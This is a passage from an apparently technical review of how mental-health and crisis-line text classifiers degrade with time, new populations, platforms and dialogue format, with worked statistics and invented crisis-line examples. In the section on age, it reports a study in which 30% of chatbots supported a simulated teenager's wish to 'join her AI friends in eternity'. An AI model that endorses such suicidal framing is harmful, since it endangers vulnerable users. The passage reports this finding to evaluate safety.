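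Two 2025 papers take other approaches to unfinished conversations. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a research competition in which programs read conversations in sequence and try to detect depression as early as possible. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, looked for pivotal moments in crisis counselling, when the expected outcome varies widely with what might be said next. Counsellors took longer to reply at the moments the method identified, and conversations were more likely to change course there. The method uses only the conversation so far, so it could run live, but it detects turning points rather than people at risk. Neither paper measures how many suicidal texters a triage model would find from their first messages.

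### Separating time from the pipeline

A silent test measures the effects of time and of the live pipeline together. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to separate them, using a model built on structured hospital records rather than text. The model used 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, such as medications and ward locations, to predict which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital would develop a bowel infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which often spreads in hospitals.

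The method needs three scores from the same unchanged model. Let A₁ be the data from the earlier period, taken from the archive, and L₂ the data that the model read live in the later period. Once the later period is over, the researchers extract the same cases again from the archive, which gives A₂. If p is any measure where higher is better, then:

total gap = p(A₁) − p(L₂)

change over time = p(A₁) − p(A₂)

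pipeline difference = p(A₂) − p(L₂)

The last two add up to the first because p(A₂) cancels. A₁ and A₂ come from different periods through the same pipeline, while A₂ and L₂ cover the same patients through different pipelines.

| Data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, July 2019 to June 2020 (A₁) | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Archive, July 2020 to June 2021 (A₂) | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live, July 2020 to June 2021 (L₂) | 0.767 | 0.189 |

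AUC fell by 0.011 in total, from 0.778 to 0.767. Change over time raised it slightly, by 0.005 (from 0.778 to 0.783), and the pipeline difference lowered it by 0.016 (from 0.783 to 0.767). Because these two effects have opposite signs, expressing them as percentages of the total gap (−45% and 145%) is of little use.

The result was different for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so an increase means worse performance. Change over time accounted for 0.023 of the increase and the pipeline for 0.003, or roughly 90% and 10%. The live pipeline slightly worsened the ranking of patients, and change over the year mainly made the probabilities less accurate.

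The total gap in AUC was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056), and neither was the part attributed to the pipeline. Ötles and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling each dataset separately. But A₂ and L₂ contain the same 26,864 hospital stays, so resampling them in pairs would probably have given a narrower interval for the pipeline part.

Comparing the inputs gives firmer evidence that the pipelines differed. For a fifth of the inputs, the live and archived values differed in more than 1% of cases. The risk scores differed by at least 0.5 for 46 stays, and 41 of these included many days on which the live pipeline failed to run. Using data from the first half of the test, the researchers also replaced the live inputs with archived values, one group at a time. Replacing the medication histories raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787, much more than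 replacing any other group did.

Some of the causes had simple remedies. The two pipelines processed ward location codes differently, and running the same code in both would fix this. Doctors often cancel or change medication orders, so the researchers switched to records of medication that patients had received. Other inputs arrive late. For example, a flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. A model trained on the archive may rely on that flag, which can be missing when the model runs live.

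### The same steps at a crisis line

Suppose, with invented numbers, a crisis line tests a model on finished, scrubbed conversations from the first half of 2025. It then runs the model silently for the first half of 2026, scoring each conversation after the texter's third message. Each period contains 400 true crises, and the threshold stays the same. In September 2026, after staff have completed their records, the line extracts the 2026 conversations from the archive and scores them again, both in full and cut off after the third message.

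| Text that the model reads | Period | Crises flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished conversation from the archive | 2025 | 328 of 400 | 0.82 |
| Finished conversation from the archive | 2026 | 312 of 400 | 0.78 |
| Archived text up to the third message | 2026 | 280 of 400 | 0.70 |
| Live text | 2026 | 272 of 400 | 0.68 |

The total gap is 0.82 − 0.68 = 0.14. Change over time accounts for 0.04 of it (29%), and the pipeline difference for 0.10 (71%). Of the pipeline difference (third row), 0.08 comes from reading only the opening and 0.02 from other differences, such as names removed from the archive. Training on openings might recover part of the 0.08. Running the scrubbing program on live text would recover at most about 0.02.

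The line should also check which of these differences could be due to chance. The archived and live versions for 2026 cover the same 400 crises, so the line can compare them case by case. If the model flags 50 crises only in the archived version and 10 only in the live version, the pipeline difference is (50 − 10) / 400 = 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.14. The data for 2025 and 2026 cover different people, so the estimate of change over time is less precise, with an interval from about −0.015 to 0.095. The line therefore has good evidence of a pipeline problem, but the apparent decline since 2025 could be due to chance.

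This comparison works only if the line gives every version of a conversation the same final label. The line also has to save the exact text the model read, because staff may later correct or scrub the stored copy.

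## Changes over time in language, users and labels

Scoring a fixed model on archived data from two different years shows how much its accuracy has changed, but not why. Usually people are using new words or using familiar words differently, different people are making contact about different problems, or staff have changed how they label conversations. Randomly splitting the archive into training and test sets hides these changes because both sets cover the same period.

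### New words and new meanings

New words can spread within weeks. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) reports that "corona" appeared 123 times in reader comments on a large German newspaper's website in January and February 2020, and 3,019 times in March and April. A model that gives each word its own weight, as CMD-1 does, ignores words missing from its training data. More recent language models break an unfamiliar word into known pieces. This helps with misspellings, but the pieces of "covid" reveal little about what it means.

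New meanings are harder to notice because the word is familiar. In *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) studied models that estimate depression from social media posts and found that "panic", "isolated" and "cuts" appeared in different contexts in 2020 than before. Someone who wrote about being isolated in 2019 was probably lonely, but in April 2020 the same person might just have been in quarantine. This is concept shift, because the same sentence now needs a different label.

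Harrigian and Dredze also compared models that used different sets of words. The models had nearly the same F1 on held-out posts but produced different estimates of how depression changed during the pandemic, with some showing a rise and others a fall.

A small increase in false alarms can produce this result. At an event rate of 5%, the classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 13.5% of messages. If "isolated" then triggers extra false alarms and specificity falls to 0.88, it flags 15.4%. Anyone using the flags to track distress would see a 14% rise, although the number of people in crisis had not changed. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, F1 would fall only from 0.84 to 0.83.

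### A different mix of users and problems

The pandemic also changed what people talked about. *Mental Health Pandemic during the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2022) compared depression-related discussions on Reddit's loneliness forums before and during the pandemic. The number of discussions rose significantly, and the dominant topic changed from dating to online interaction and community. Forum posts are only an indirect guide to demand on crisis lines, but a similar change in crisis line conversations would cause both label shift and covariate shift.

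A change in the event rate and a change in topics can partly cancel each other in the scores. Suppose the event rate rises from 5% to 8%, while recall falls from 0.80 to 0.70 because the model handles the new topics badly. If specificity stays at 0.90, precision rises from 0.30 to 0.38. A service that checked only whether its flags were correct would conclude that the model had improved, even though it now missed 30% of people in crisis instead of 20%.

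### Changes in labelling

The labels in American hospital records changed in October 2015, when hospitals switched from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the much more detailed tenth (ICD-10) for coding diagnoses. Liu, He and Huang (2024), in *Time Matters*, trained models to predict these codes from discharge summaries written between 2008 and 2019. They used software to convert the codes of summaries that had only ICD-9 codes. But one old code can correspond to several new ones, so a converted label may differ from the one a hospital coder would choose. A model trained on the early summaries may therefore score worse on the late ones even if doctors still write in the same way.

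Crisis lines can face the same problem even when their codes don't formally change. For instance, a new supervisor might ask counsellors to record passive thoughts of death as suicide risk. The archive would then contain similar conversations with different labels, and nothing in the text would explain the difference.

### What a random split hides

Shuffling puts text from every period of the archive in both the training set and the test set. If a new word entered the archive in its last year, both sets contain examples of it, so the test doesn't measure how well the model would have performed when the word was new. The same is true of a new group of users.

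When labelling rules change, a model can score well in testing by giving answers that are now wrong. In an invented example, an archive contains 1,000 conversations about racist insults. Staff labelled 800 as bullying under the old rules and 200 as racism under the new ones. If the texts look alike, the model will learn to answer "bullying". It will be right on about 80% of these conversations in a random test split, but on none of them in live use, where only the new rules apply.

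Justen and colleagues measured how much a random split can overstate a model's performance. They had 256,173 comments from November 2018 to June 2020, of which moderators had rejected about 6.5%, and they randomly discarded accepted comments until the two classes were equal in size. They trained one classifier on comments from the whole period, as in a random split, and another on the same amount of data from the first year only. They then tested both on the same comments from the last eight months, none of which had been used in training.

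Overall, the random-split model had an F1 of 0.632 and the temporal-split model 0.590. The monthly scores are more informative:

| Test month | Random split, F1 | Temporal split, F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
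| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

Between November and February, the difference stayed at or below about 0.05 and did not grow steadily. It jumped in March, when the pandemic began to appear in the comments, and stayed high. Even the random-split model lost 0.12 over the eight months. Only a third of its training comments came from those months, which may explain part of its decline. The researchers balanced the classes only across the whole dataset, so the share of rejected comments may also have varied from month to month.

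In a fast-moving event, a performance gap can open within days. *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (Pramanick, Beck and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison on disaster tweets, using BERT, a language model released in 2018. One dataset held about 22,000 tweets from the 17 days around Hurricane Sandy's landfall in New York in 2012. The model had to decide whether each tweet was relevant to the storm. When trained on the first half of the period, it had an F1 of 81.2 on tweets from the second half, 6.5 points lower than the 87.7 of a model trained on tweets from both halves. The average gaps were 4.4 and 4.1 points in two collections covering 26 and 19 other disasters. Time-aware training narrowed the gap on the hurricane tweets but did not close it.

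Neither study used health conversations. Conversations on a crisis line probably change more slowly than tweets during a hurricane, because people contact the line about bullying or self-harm all year. But a local disaster or a celebrity's suicide could change those conversations just as quickly.

### Measuring decay

A single temporal split gives one estimate of the loss, for one pair of periods. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, describe a way to use every pair:

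1. Divide the archive into N years, and draw the same number of texts from each, with the same share of each class.
2. Split each year's texts into a training set, a small development set and a test set.
3. Train a model on year i and score it on the test set of every year j, including year i itself.
4. Calculate the time gap G = j − i for each pair. A positive gap means that the test texts are newer than the training texts.
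5. Average the scores of all pairs with the same gap.

If F(i, j) is the F1 of a model trained on year i and tested on year j, the average for gap G is:

S(G) = [sum of F(i, j) over all pairs with j − i = G] / (N − |G|)

Plotting S(G) against G gives the decay curve. Each S(G) is an average over the available pairs, which become fewer as the gap widens. Six years of data give six pairs with no gap but only one with a gap of five years, so the curve is least reliable at the largest gaps.

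Alkhalifa and colleagues applied this to three datasets, none of them about health. Performance fell most steeply on tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, which the models had to classify as supportive or opposed. The score of BERT, the best model on this task, fell by more than 10% on texts five years newer than its training data and by more than 15% on texts five years older, though each figure comes from a single pair of years. Performance declined less on general tweets from 2013 to 2020, classified as positive or negative. On book reviews from 2000 to 2018, models showed almost no decline when tested on reviews later than their training data, and scores sometimes rose.

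Vocabulary change probably explains this. Few words entered or left the book reviews, and their total vocabulary shrank over time, while both sets of tweets gained words. The researchers also tested a warning measure that needs no labels: the number of words that two years share, divided by the number that occur only in the test year. Its correlation with F1 was between 0.49 and 0.58 across the three datasets. It therefore accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in scores, so it can help decide when to check a classifier but cannot replace the check.

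The choice of model changed the level of the curve more than its shape, and the model that was best within its own year usually remained best later. These models date from 2019 or earlier. Because the classes were kept at equal shares, the curves exclude label shift, and a service whose event rate varies would see larger changes in precision than they show.

### Two ways to count the loss

A decay curve compares one model's scores on two test sets, and the later set may simply be easier or harder than the earlier one. A different comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data:

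decline of the old model = F(i, i) − F(i, j)

cost of old training data = F(j, j) − F(i, j)

The first shows whether the archive score still holds, and the second shows whether training on newer data would help. The results can be opposite, as they are in a study of depression labels.

In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) revisited a widely used dataset that labels Twitter users as depressed if they had mentioned a depression diagnosis in a tweet, and includes a comparison group without such a tweet. The original posts ran from 2012 to 2015. The researchers added later posts from the same accounts, up to 2021, and kept the original labels. They trained a logistic regression on each of three periods and tested each model on all three, using different people for training and testing. The table gives the average AUC over 1,000 random splits of the users.

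| Training posts | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The model trained on the oldest posts scored 0.71 on posts from its own period and 0.69 on the newest posts. But a model trained on the newest posts scored only 0.68 on them, so retraining would not have helped. Ageing labels may be the reason. Someone who disclosed a diagnosis in 2014 may have recovered by 2019, but their 2019 posts still carry the depression label. Harrigian and Dredze could not determine whether the labels had become less accurate or the signs of depression had become weaker. They warn developers against assuming that newer posts make better training data when the labels are old.

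This problem affects crisis lines less, because counsellors label each conversation when it happens. The problem would matter for a model that predicts risk from a person's earlier contacts and treats an old risk rating as current.

### Biomedical text

Liu and colleagues used the second comparison, which measures how much old training data lowers performance, on three biomedical tasks. The tasks were predicting the 50 most common diagnosis codes from hospital notes in four three-year periods, finding the names of proteins in research abstracts, and answering questions from short extracts of research papers. For the notes and the protein names, almost every model trained on another period scored significantly worse than one trained on the test period. For the questions, only some models applied to later periods scored significantly worse, and none applied to earlier periods did.

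The researchers then measured how much the texts differed between each pair of periods and compared this with the loss in performance. With their best measure of similarity, the correlation was 0.86 for the notes, 0.97 for the protein names and 0.62 for the questions. With a simple count of shared words, it was 0.68, 0.77 and 0.36, and the last figure was not statistically significant. Changes in the text therefore predicted losses well for the notes and protein names, but less well for the questions.

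These correlations may be too high. With four periods, training on one and testing on another gives 12 combinations, but the published significance levels fit 16 data points, which suggests that the calculation also included the four cases where a model was tested on its own period. Those cases have the greatest similarity and, by definition, no loss, so they would strengthen the correlation even if similarity and loss were unrelated in the other 12.

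The largest loss did not always come with the widest time gap. For hospital notes, it came between the first and last periods, although the change in diagnosis codes may have contributed. For protein names, the worst result came from a model trained on a 2011 dataset and tested on one from 2009, even though a 2013 dataset allowed a wider gap. But the 2011 dataset concerned infectious diseases, so its subject, rather than the two-year gap, may have caused the loss. A crisis line could similarly attribute a drop in performance to the passage of time when a new school contract had changed who was texting.

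### Looking forwards and backwards

In another test, Justen and colleagues divided the newspaper comments into five consecutive blocks of 5,007 comments, each covering four months. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when a model was tested on comments newer than its training data, but changed little or not at all when the comments were older. They suggest that old vocabulary stays in use in news coverage as new words are added. Training data from 2020 therefore includes most of the words used in 2019, but a model trained on 2019 data has no examples of "lockdown" as it was used in 2020.

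Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in the questions about research papers. They tested models on questions about COVID-19 from 2021 to 2023, scoring each answer by its overlap with an expert's. A model trained on questions from 2013 to 2015 scored 0.376, compared with 0.419 for one trained on questions from the same period as the test.

The asymmetry may depend on where the major event falls in the data. The pandemic came at the end of Justen and colleagues' dataset, so it was new to the models only in forward tests. Harrigian and Dredze's depression models showed the opposite pattern. The older model held up on newer posts, while the newer models lost 0.05 to 0.06 in AUC on the oldest ones. A health service should not assume that a model that does well on older conversations will do equally well on new ones, or use a backward test to estimate the forward loss.

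### Measurements on newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that larger language models have not removed the problem, though none of it measures a classifier on health conversations. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports tests of how well language models trained on text from one year predict text from another. They did best on nearby years, and worse on future text than on past text. *Drift Happens* (2026) includes a task that classifies research papers by subject. The features that raised accuracy most within the training period were also the first to degrade. This is compatible with Alkhalifa and colleagues' finding that the best model usually stays best, since a model can lose more accuracy than the others and still be the most accurate.

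*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises two evaluations in which language models had trouble with newer information. Zhu and colleagues found that newer models were more capable, but their performance often declined faster on tasks about events after their release. Vladika and colleagues asked eight large models medical questions whose accepted answers had changed with new evidence, and the models often gave the outdated answer. This second result is close to concept shift, because the question stays the same while the right answer changes.

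Familiar wording may also help a large language model more than it helps a person. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answered questions about Wikipedia passages less accurately as years of editing moved the passages away from their earlier wording, while human accuracy stayed relatively stable.

Services that use another company's hosted model face a further problem because the company can change it. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini classified the same 12 school mathematics tasks twice, seven weeks apart, with a known update in between. It was right on seven tasks each time, but three correct answers had become wrong and three wrong ones had become right. Random variation between runs could explain some of these changes,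 and 12 tasks are very few. Still, anyone who recorded only the total score would have missed all six changes, so services need to keep the individual outputs as well.

### Gradual decay or sudden events

There is evidence of both gradual and sudden change. Alkhalifa and colleagues tracked how the contexts of short phrases changed from year to year, and described the change as gradual. But for one phrase, which was praise addressed to Donald Trump, similarity to its earliest context fell from 0.85 in 2014 to 0.52 in 2020, and almost half of that fall came between 2015 and 2016, the year he was elected.

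The clearest evidence of sudden change comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) reports that word meanings on Twitter changed more across the start of the pandemic than from month to month afterwards. However, the pandemic tweets were all about COVID-19, so a change of topic may explain part of the difference. According to Justen and colleagues, Müller and Salathé found that the performance of older classifiers of attitudes to vaccines fell suddenly by about 20% in early 2020. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports drops in accuracy of up to 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about elections.

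Decay curves can make sudden change look gradual. Suppose that an archive covers six years, and that one event at the end of the third year changes the language permanently. A model scores 0.80 on any year on its own side of the event and 0.70 on any year on the other side. Averaging by time gap gives:

| Time gap in years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that span the event | 0 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
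| Average F1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The curve appears to show three years of steady decline, although nothing changed in five of the six years. The full grid of training and test years would show the break, so developers should publish it alongside the averages.

How long an archive score stays valid depends on which kind of change dominates. If recall falls steadily by 0.02 a year and a service can tolerate a loss of 0.05, the score stays valid for about two and a half years. Retraining on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, suits this kind of steady decline.

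If losses come with events, the age of the score matters much less. Suppose that serious events arrive at random, on average once every four years, and that each causes a larger loss than the service can tolerate. The chance that the score is still valid after t years is then e^(−t/4), which is 78% after one year and 61% after two. A test as long as FAIIR's eight-month one would have an 85% chance of including no such event, so a good result would be little guide to how the model would perform after the next one. The score could also become invalid the week after the test ends, and on a quarterly schedule the outdated model might keep running for up to three months.

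## Moving between populations and channels

A classifier can lose accuracy even when no time has passed, if a service applies it to people or a medium that the archive did not cover. A youth line might adopt a classifier built for adults, or a telephone helpline might run a text-line classifier on transcripts of its calls. Scores often fall after such a move. But a low score on another service's data may only mean that the other service labels its conversations differently, which needs a different remedy.

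### What changes with the group or the medium

The most obvious difference between populations or channels is wording. People may express distress in words the model has rarely seen, or use familiar words in another sense, as also happens when language changes over time. A teenager who writes "I'm dead" usually means that something is funny, so the right label can depend on who wrote the words.

Groups also differ in how directly they write. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of chatbots for caregivers, presented four models with crisis signals across 17 scenarios. On average, the models detected 36.9% of direct statements such as "I want to die" but only 13.8% of indirect signs such as stockpiling pills. A language model judged the responses and the scores are provisional, but all four models did worse on the indirect signs. A classifier tested mainly on people who state their intentions will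 probably do worse for people who only hint at them.

Event rates can differ far more between services than they usually do from year to year, and a classifier's precision changes with the event rate. At SafeUT, where 14.7% of encounters were higher risk, the classifier's recall and specificity imply a precision of about 0.60. At the 1% rate that Stamatis and colleagues found in their random sample of conversations with the chatbot Ash, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 0.08.

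Labelling rules also differ. CMD-1's labellers counted "I need help" as a crisis, while SafeUT's positive class began at moderate suicide risk. Length and turn structure vary too, and they matter most when a model trained on single posts is used on conversations.

### Depression markers and race

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) directly tested transfer between Black and White Americans in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in each half. Participants shared their status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depression severity. Earlier research had linked depression to frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". In this study, use of these words rose with severity among White participants but not among Black participants, who used them more overall. Five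 of 23 topics about negative emotion, including self-criticism and despair, showed the same pattern.

The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported severity, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Training posts | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
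|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

A loss between groups can be measured in the same two ways as a loss over time. For the model trained on White participants, the correlation fell from 0.392 on White participants to 0.132 on Black participants, a loss of 0.26. Training on Black participants' own posts should recover this loss if unfamiliar language is the only problem, but the resulting correlation was 0.126, which is 0.006 lower. With about 434 people in each group, the margin of error on each of the two low correlations is roughly 0.09, so a modest benefit is possible, but one large enough to close the gap is very unlikely. Models built on BERT showed the same pattern with slightly lower correlations.

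This result is awkward for developers, who usually respond to such a gap by collecting more text from the neglected group. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not appear in Black people's language in the same way, or may appear in features they did not examine, such as tone and speech rate. Rai also told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that a model might need more data to learn the patterns in Black users' posts. The questionnaire may also measure severity less accurately in one group, which would lower both correlations in the right-hand column.

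Facebook updates are very different from crisis conversations, where people get in touch to talk about their distress, so the gap could be much smaller in those conversations. Still, a crisis line that finds a similar gap should test whether extra data from the group closes it before relying on that remedy.

### FAIIR's scores by group

Obadinma and colleagues compared their tagger's performance across groups of users within a single service, Kids Help Phone. They grouped users by gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity and other aspects of identity, using answers to an optional survey after the conversation. F1 ranged from 0.59 for trans female users to 0.69 for users in the "unspecified" ethnicity category, and most groups scored between 0.63 and 0.66. The researchers concluded that the tagger performs consistently across groups.

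The evidence for this is much stronger for some groups than for others. The 95% margin of error on an average F1 is about 1.96 × s / √n, where n is the number of conversations and s is the standard deviation of F1 across conversations. The margins below assume that s is 0.3. It could be as high as about 0.5, which would make every margin two thirds wider.

| Group | Conversations | F1 | Approximate margin |
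|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5,955 | 0.65 | ±0.01 |
| Male | 1,236 | 0.64 | ±0.02 |
| European ancestry | 2,376 | 0.65 | ±0.01 |
| African or Caribbean | 134 | 0.61 | ±0.05 |
| Agender | 35 | 0.65 | ±0.10 |
| Trans female | 32 | 0.59 | ±0.10 |
| First Nations | 10 | 0.66 | ±0.19 |

On this assumption, the data rule out a gap of more than about 3 points between female and male users. F1 for African or Caribbean users was 4 points lower than for users of European ancestry, but the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 9 points. For First Nations users, the data are compatible with almost any plausible gap. Their recall of 0.73 was the lowest of any group, but recall was 0.88, among the highest, in the 74 conversations from users who gave their ethnicity as Indigenous. First Nations people are Indigenous, so chance probably explains much of this difference.

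To support their conclusion, Obadinma and colleagues cite a one-sample t-test with a p-value below 0.001 and interpret it as showing no significant difference between the group scores and the overall score. A p-value that low is instead strong evidence of a difference, because it is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference.

The p-value does not follow from the published scores either. A one-sample t-test of the group F1 scores against the overall F1 of 0.64 gives a p-value of roughly 0.3. A test against zero, the default in some statistical software, would give a value far below 0.001 but show only that the tool's F1 is above zero. The article does not specify which test the researchers ran.

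Even a correct t-test of this kind could not establish fairness, because it only compares the average of the group scores with the overall score. If half the groups scored 0.54 and the other half 0.74, the average would be 0.64 and the test would show no difference. The test also gives ten First Nations conversations the same weight as 5,955 from female users. A better analysis would estimate the gap between each group and everyone else, with a confidence interval for each.

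Only 17% of service users answered the survey, and those who did may also be unusual. If the group scores come from the main test set of 140,795 conversations, about 5.6% of those conversations have a stated gender and 2.2% a stated ethnicity. Recall averages about 0.86 for the conversations with a stated gender, compared with 0.81 for the whole test set. If both averages were calculated the same way, the difference between respondents and everyone else is larger than most of the differences between groups. People who leave mid-conversation are unlikely to fill in a survey afterwards, and their conversations may also contain less text for the model to use.

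Other services have the same difficulty. *Empath* (2026), a study of emotion in Crisis Text Line conversations about grief, identified Black texters through an optional survey after the conversation.

An average over 19 tags can also hide a gap in the most important one. If a fifth of the 134 African or Caribbean conversations concerned suicide, recall for that tag would depend on 27 conversations, and an observed recall of 0.87 would have a confidence interval from about 0.70 to 0.95. The scores also cannot measure errors that the model shares with the responders who supplied the labels. If responders often overlook abuse when boys describe it, the model will learn to overlook it too, and its score for boys will still be high.

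### Age and language

FAIIR was trained and tested on the same youth service, so its group scores are weak evidence of how a model trained on adults would perform on young people. Most of the evidence on that question comes from chatbots. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and two colleagues (2026), all of Crisis Text Line, reviewed tests of general-purpose chatbots and AI companions. They found that chatbots did substantially worse when users disclosed risk indirectly, ambiguously or gradually, which is how adolescents often communicate. In one study, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea.

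Researchers wrote the test messages, and no study in the review examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. The tests show that indirect wording causes errors, but not how often young people use it or how much accuracy a model would lose on a youth line. A service could measure this loss by testing the same model, unchanged, on random samples of adult and youth conversations labelled by the same staff.

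Zuromski and colleagues also note that nearly all evaluations of chatbot safety have been in English. Moving to another language often adds translation as well as new wording. The researchers who worked with Lebanese helpline calls gave their best model English translations, so any error could come from the classifier or the translation. Bilingual clinicians could label a sample from the original Arabic and again from the English. If their labels change, the translation has lost or altered evidence that a better classifier could not recover.

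### Between social media platforms

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers to detect depression and tested them across several social media platforms. The models performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. They also found confounding factors that can make a model's original score too high, so part of the drop in a transfer test may come from an inflated original score.

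In depression detection, a confounding factor is anything that separates depressed users from the comparison group without being a sign of depression. For example, if the depressed users' posts came mostly from one year and the comparison posts from another, a model could tell the groups apart by the news they mention. It would score well on more data from the same source, then fail on a platform where both groups' posts came from the same year. Part of the drop would occur because the original score overstated how well the model detected depression.

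Labels taken from diagnoses that users announced in their posts can create such a shortcut. According to *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, models trained on these labels tend to learn to recognize open discussion of mental health instead of subtler symptoms. On a crisis line, where nearly everyone discusses mental health, a model that relied on this shortcut would flag almost every conversation.

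A change of platform usually brings a change of dataset too, so a simple transfer test cannot separate their effects. In *Cross-evaluation of social mining for classification of depressed online personas*, Trifan and Oliveira (2021) trained and tested models across two public Reddit datasets. Because the platform was the same, any loss in performance has to come from other differences between the datasets, such as how their creators selected and labelled users. That loss can serve as a baseline, and only a larger loss on Twitter would point to the platform itself.

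### From single posts to dialogue

Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) state in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* that current models perform much worse on dialogue than on static text. To address this problem, they built a benchmark, CRADLE-Dialogue, by using GPT-5 to convert Reddit posts into 600 conversations between a user and a listener, with an average of 15 turns each. The posts came from the benchmark in *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven types of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence.

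Four mental health professionals labelled the dialogues turn by turn. An "alert" marks the first ambiguous sign of a crisis, and a "confirm" marks the turn where its type becomes explicit. Models then labelled each user turn, given the conversation up to that point. The strictest measure counts a label as correct only if the model assigns it to the exact turn the experts chose. A looser measure requires only that the label occur somewhere in the dialogue. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 on both, 0.57 for exact turns and 0.70 for whole dialogues.

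The difference between these two scores shows that finding the right turn is harder than finding the right label. It does not measure a loss from static text to dialogue, because both scores come from the same dialogues. Byun and colleagues cite other research for the claim that performance degrades, and do not compare any model's score on the original posts with its score on the dialogues.

The results include some evidence that training on posts helps with dialogue. The table shows the F1 of three models before and after further training.

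| Model | Further training on | Whole dialogue, before → after | Exact turn, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reddit posts | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Reddit posts | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | Generated dialogues | 0.63 → 0.69 | 0.44 → 0.51 |

Training on dialogues gave the largest gain for whole dialogues. For exact turns, Qwen2.5 gained almost as much from posts as Qwen3 did from dialogues, though this comparison is rough because the models differ. GPT-5 generated both the training and test dialogues, so Qwen3 may have learned patterns in GPT-5's writing as well as the general structure of a conversation.

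For a direct test, developers could train one copy of a base model on posts and another on dialogues made from the same posts, then test both copies on the original 600 posts and the 600 dialogues. Experts would have to label both the posts and the dialogues under the same rules, because converting a post can remove or blur the evidence of a crisis.

*DistressBench* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with chatbot replies. Across many models, replies scored 0.742 on single-turn tasks and 0.685 on multi-turn ones. The researchers decline to attribute the gap to the extra turns because the two sets contain different tasks, and the multi-turn tasks may have been harder or marked more strictly.

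CRADLE-Dialogue also differs from a crisis line in ways that affect transfer. GPT-5 was instructed that the listener should not point out the type of crisis, whereas a crisis counsellor asks directly about suicide. About 73% of the dialogues contain a crisis label, a far higher share than most services would see. The dialogues are also short, whereas the 100 Crisis Text Line conversations that the *Empath* researchers labelled averaged 56 turns.

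Length matters for any model that judges each turn separately. If it wrongly flags a share q of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation with n user turns is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1%, this is about 7% for the seven or eight user turns in an average CRADLE dialogue. In a 56-turn conversation where the texter writes half the turns, it is about 25%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the increase would probably be smaller. But a threshold chosen on short dialogues could still produce far too many alerts on a crisis line, even if the model is equally accurate on each turn. In CRADLE-Dialogue, the original Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 24.5% of harmless turns, which would make it unusable at either length.

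### Calls, SMS and web chat

Unlike text messages, telephone calls have to be transcribed by speech recognition software before a text classifier can process them. If the software got 10% of words wrong and the errors were independent, it would transcribe a decisive three-word phrase correctly 73% of the time (0.9³). A caller may repeat the point in other words, so the loss in recall should be smaller than 27%. But errors are probably more common when callers cry, whisper or have an accent unfamiliar to the software, so recall may fall most for some of the most distressed callers. Even an accurate transcript omits tone and speech rate.

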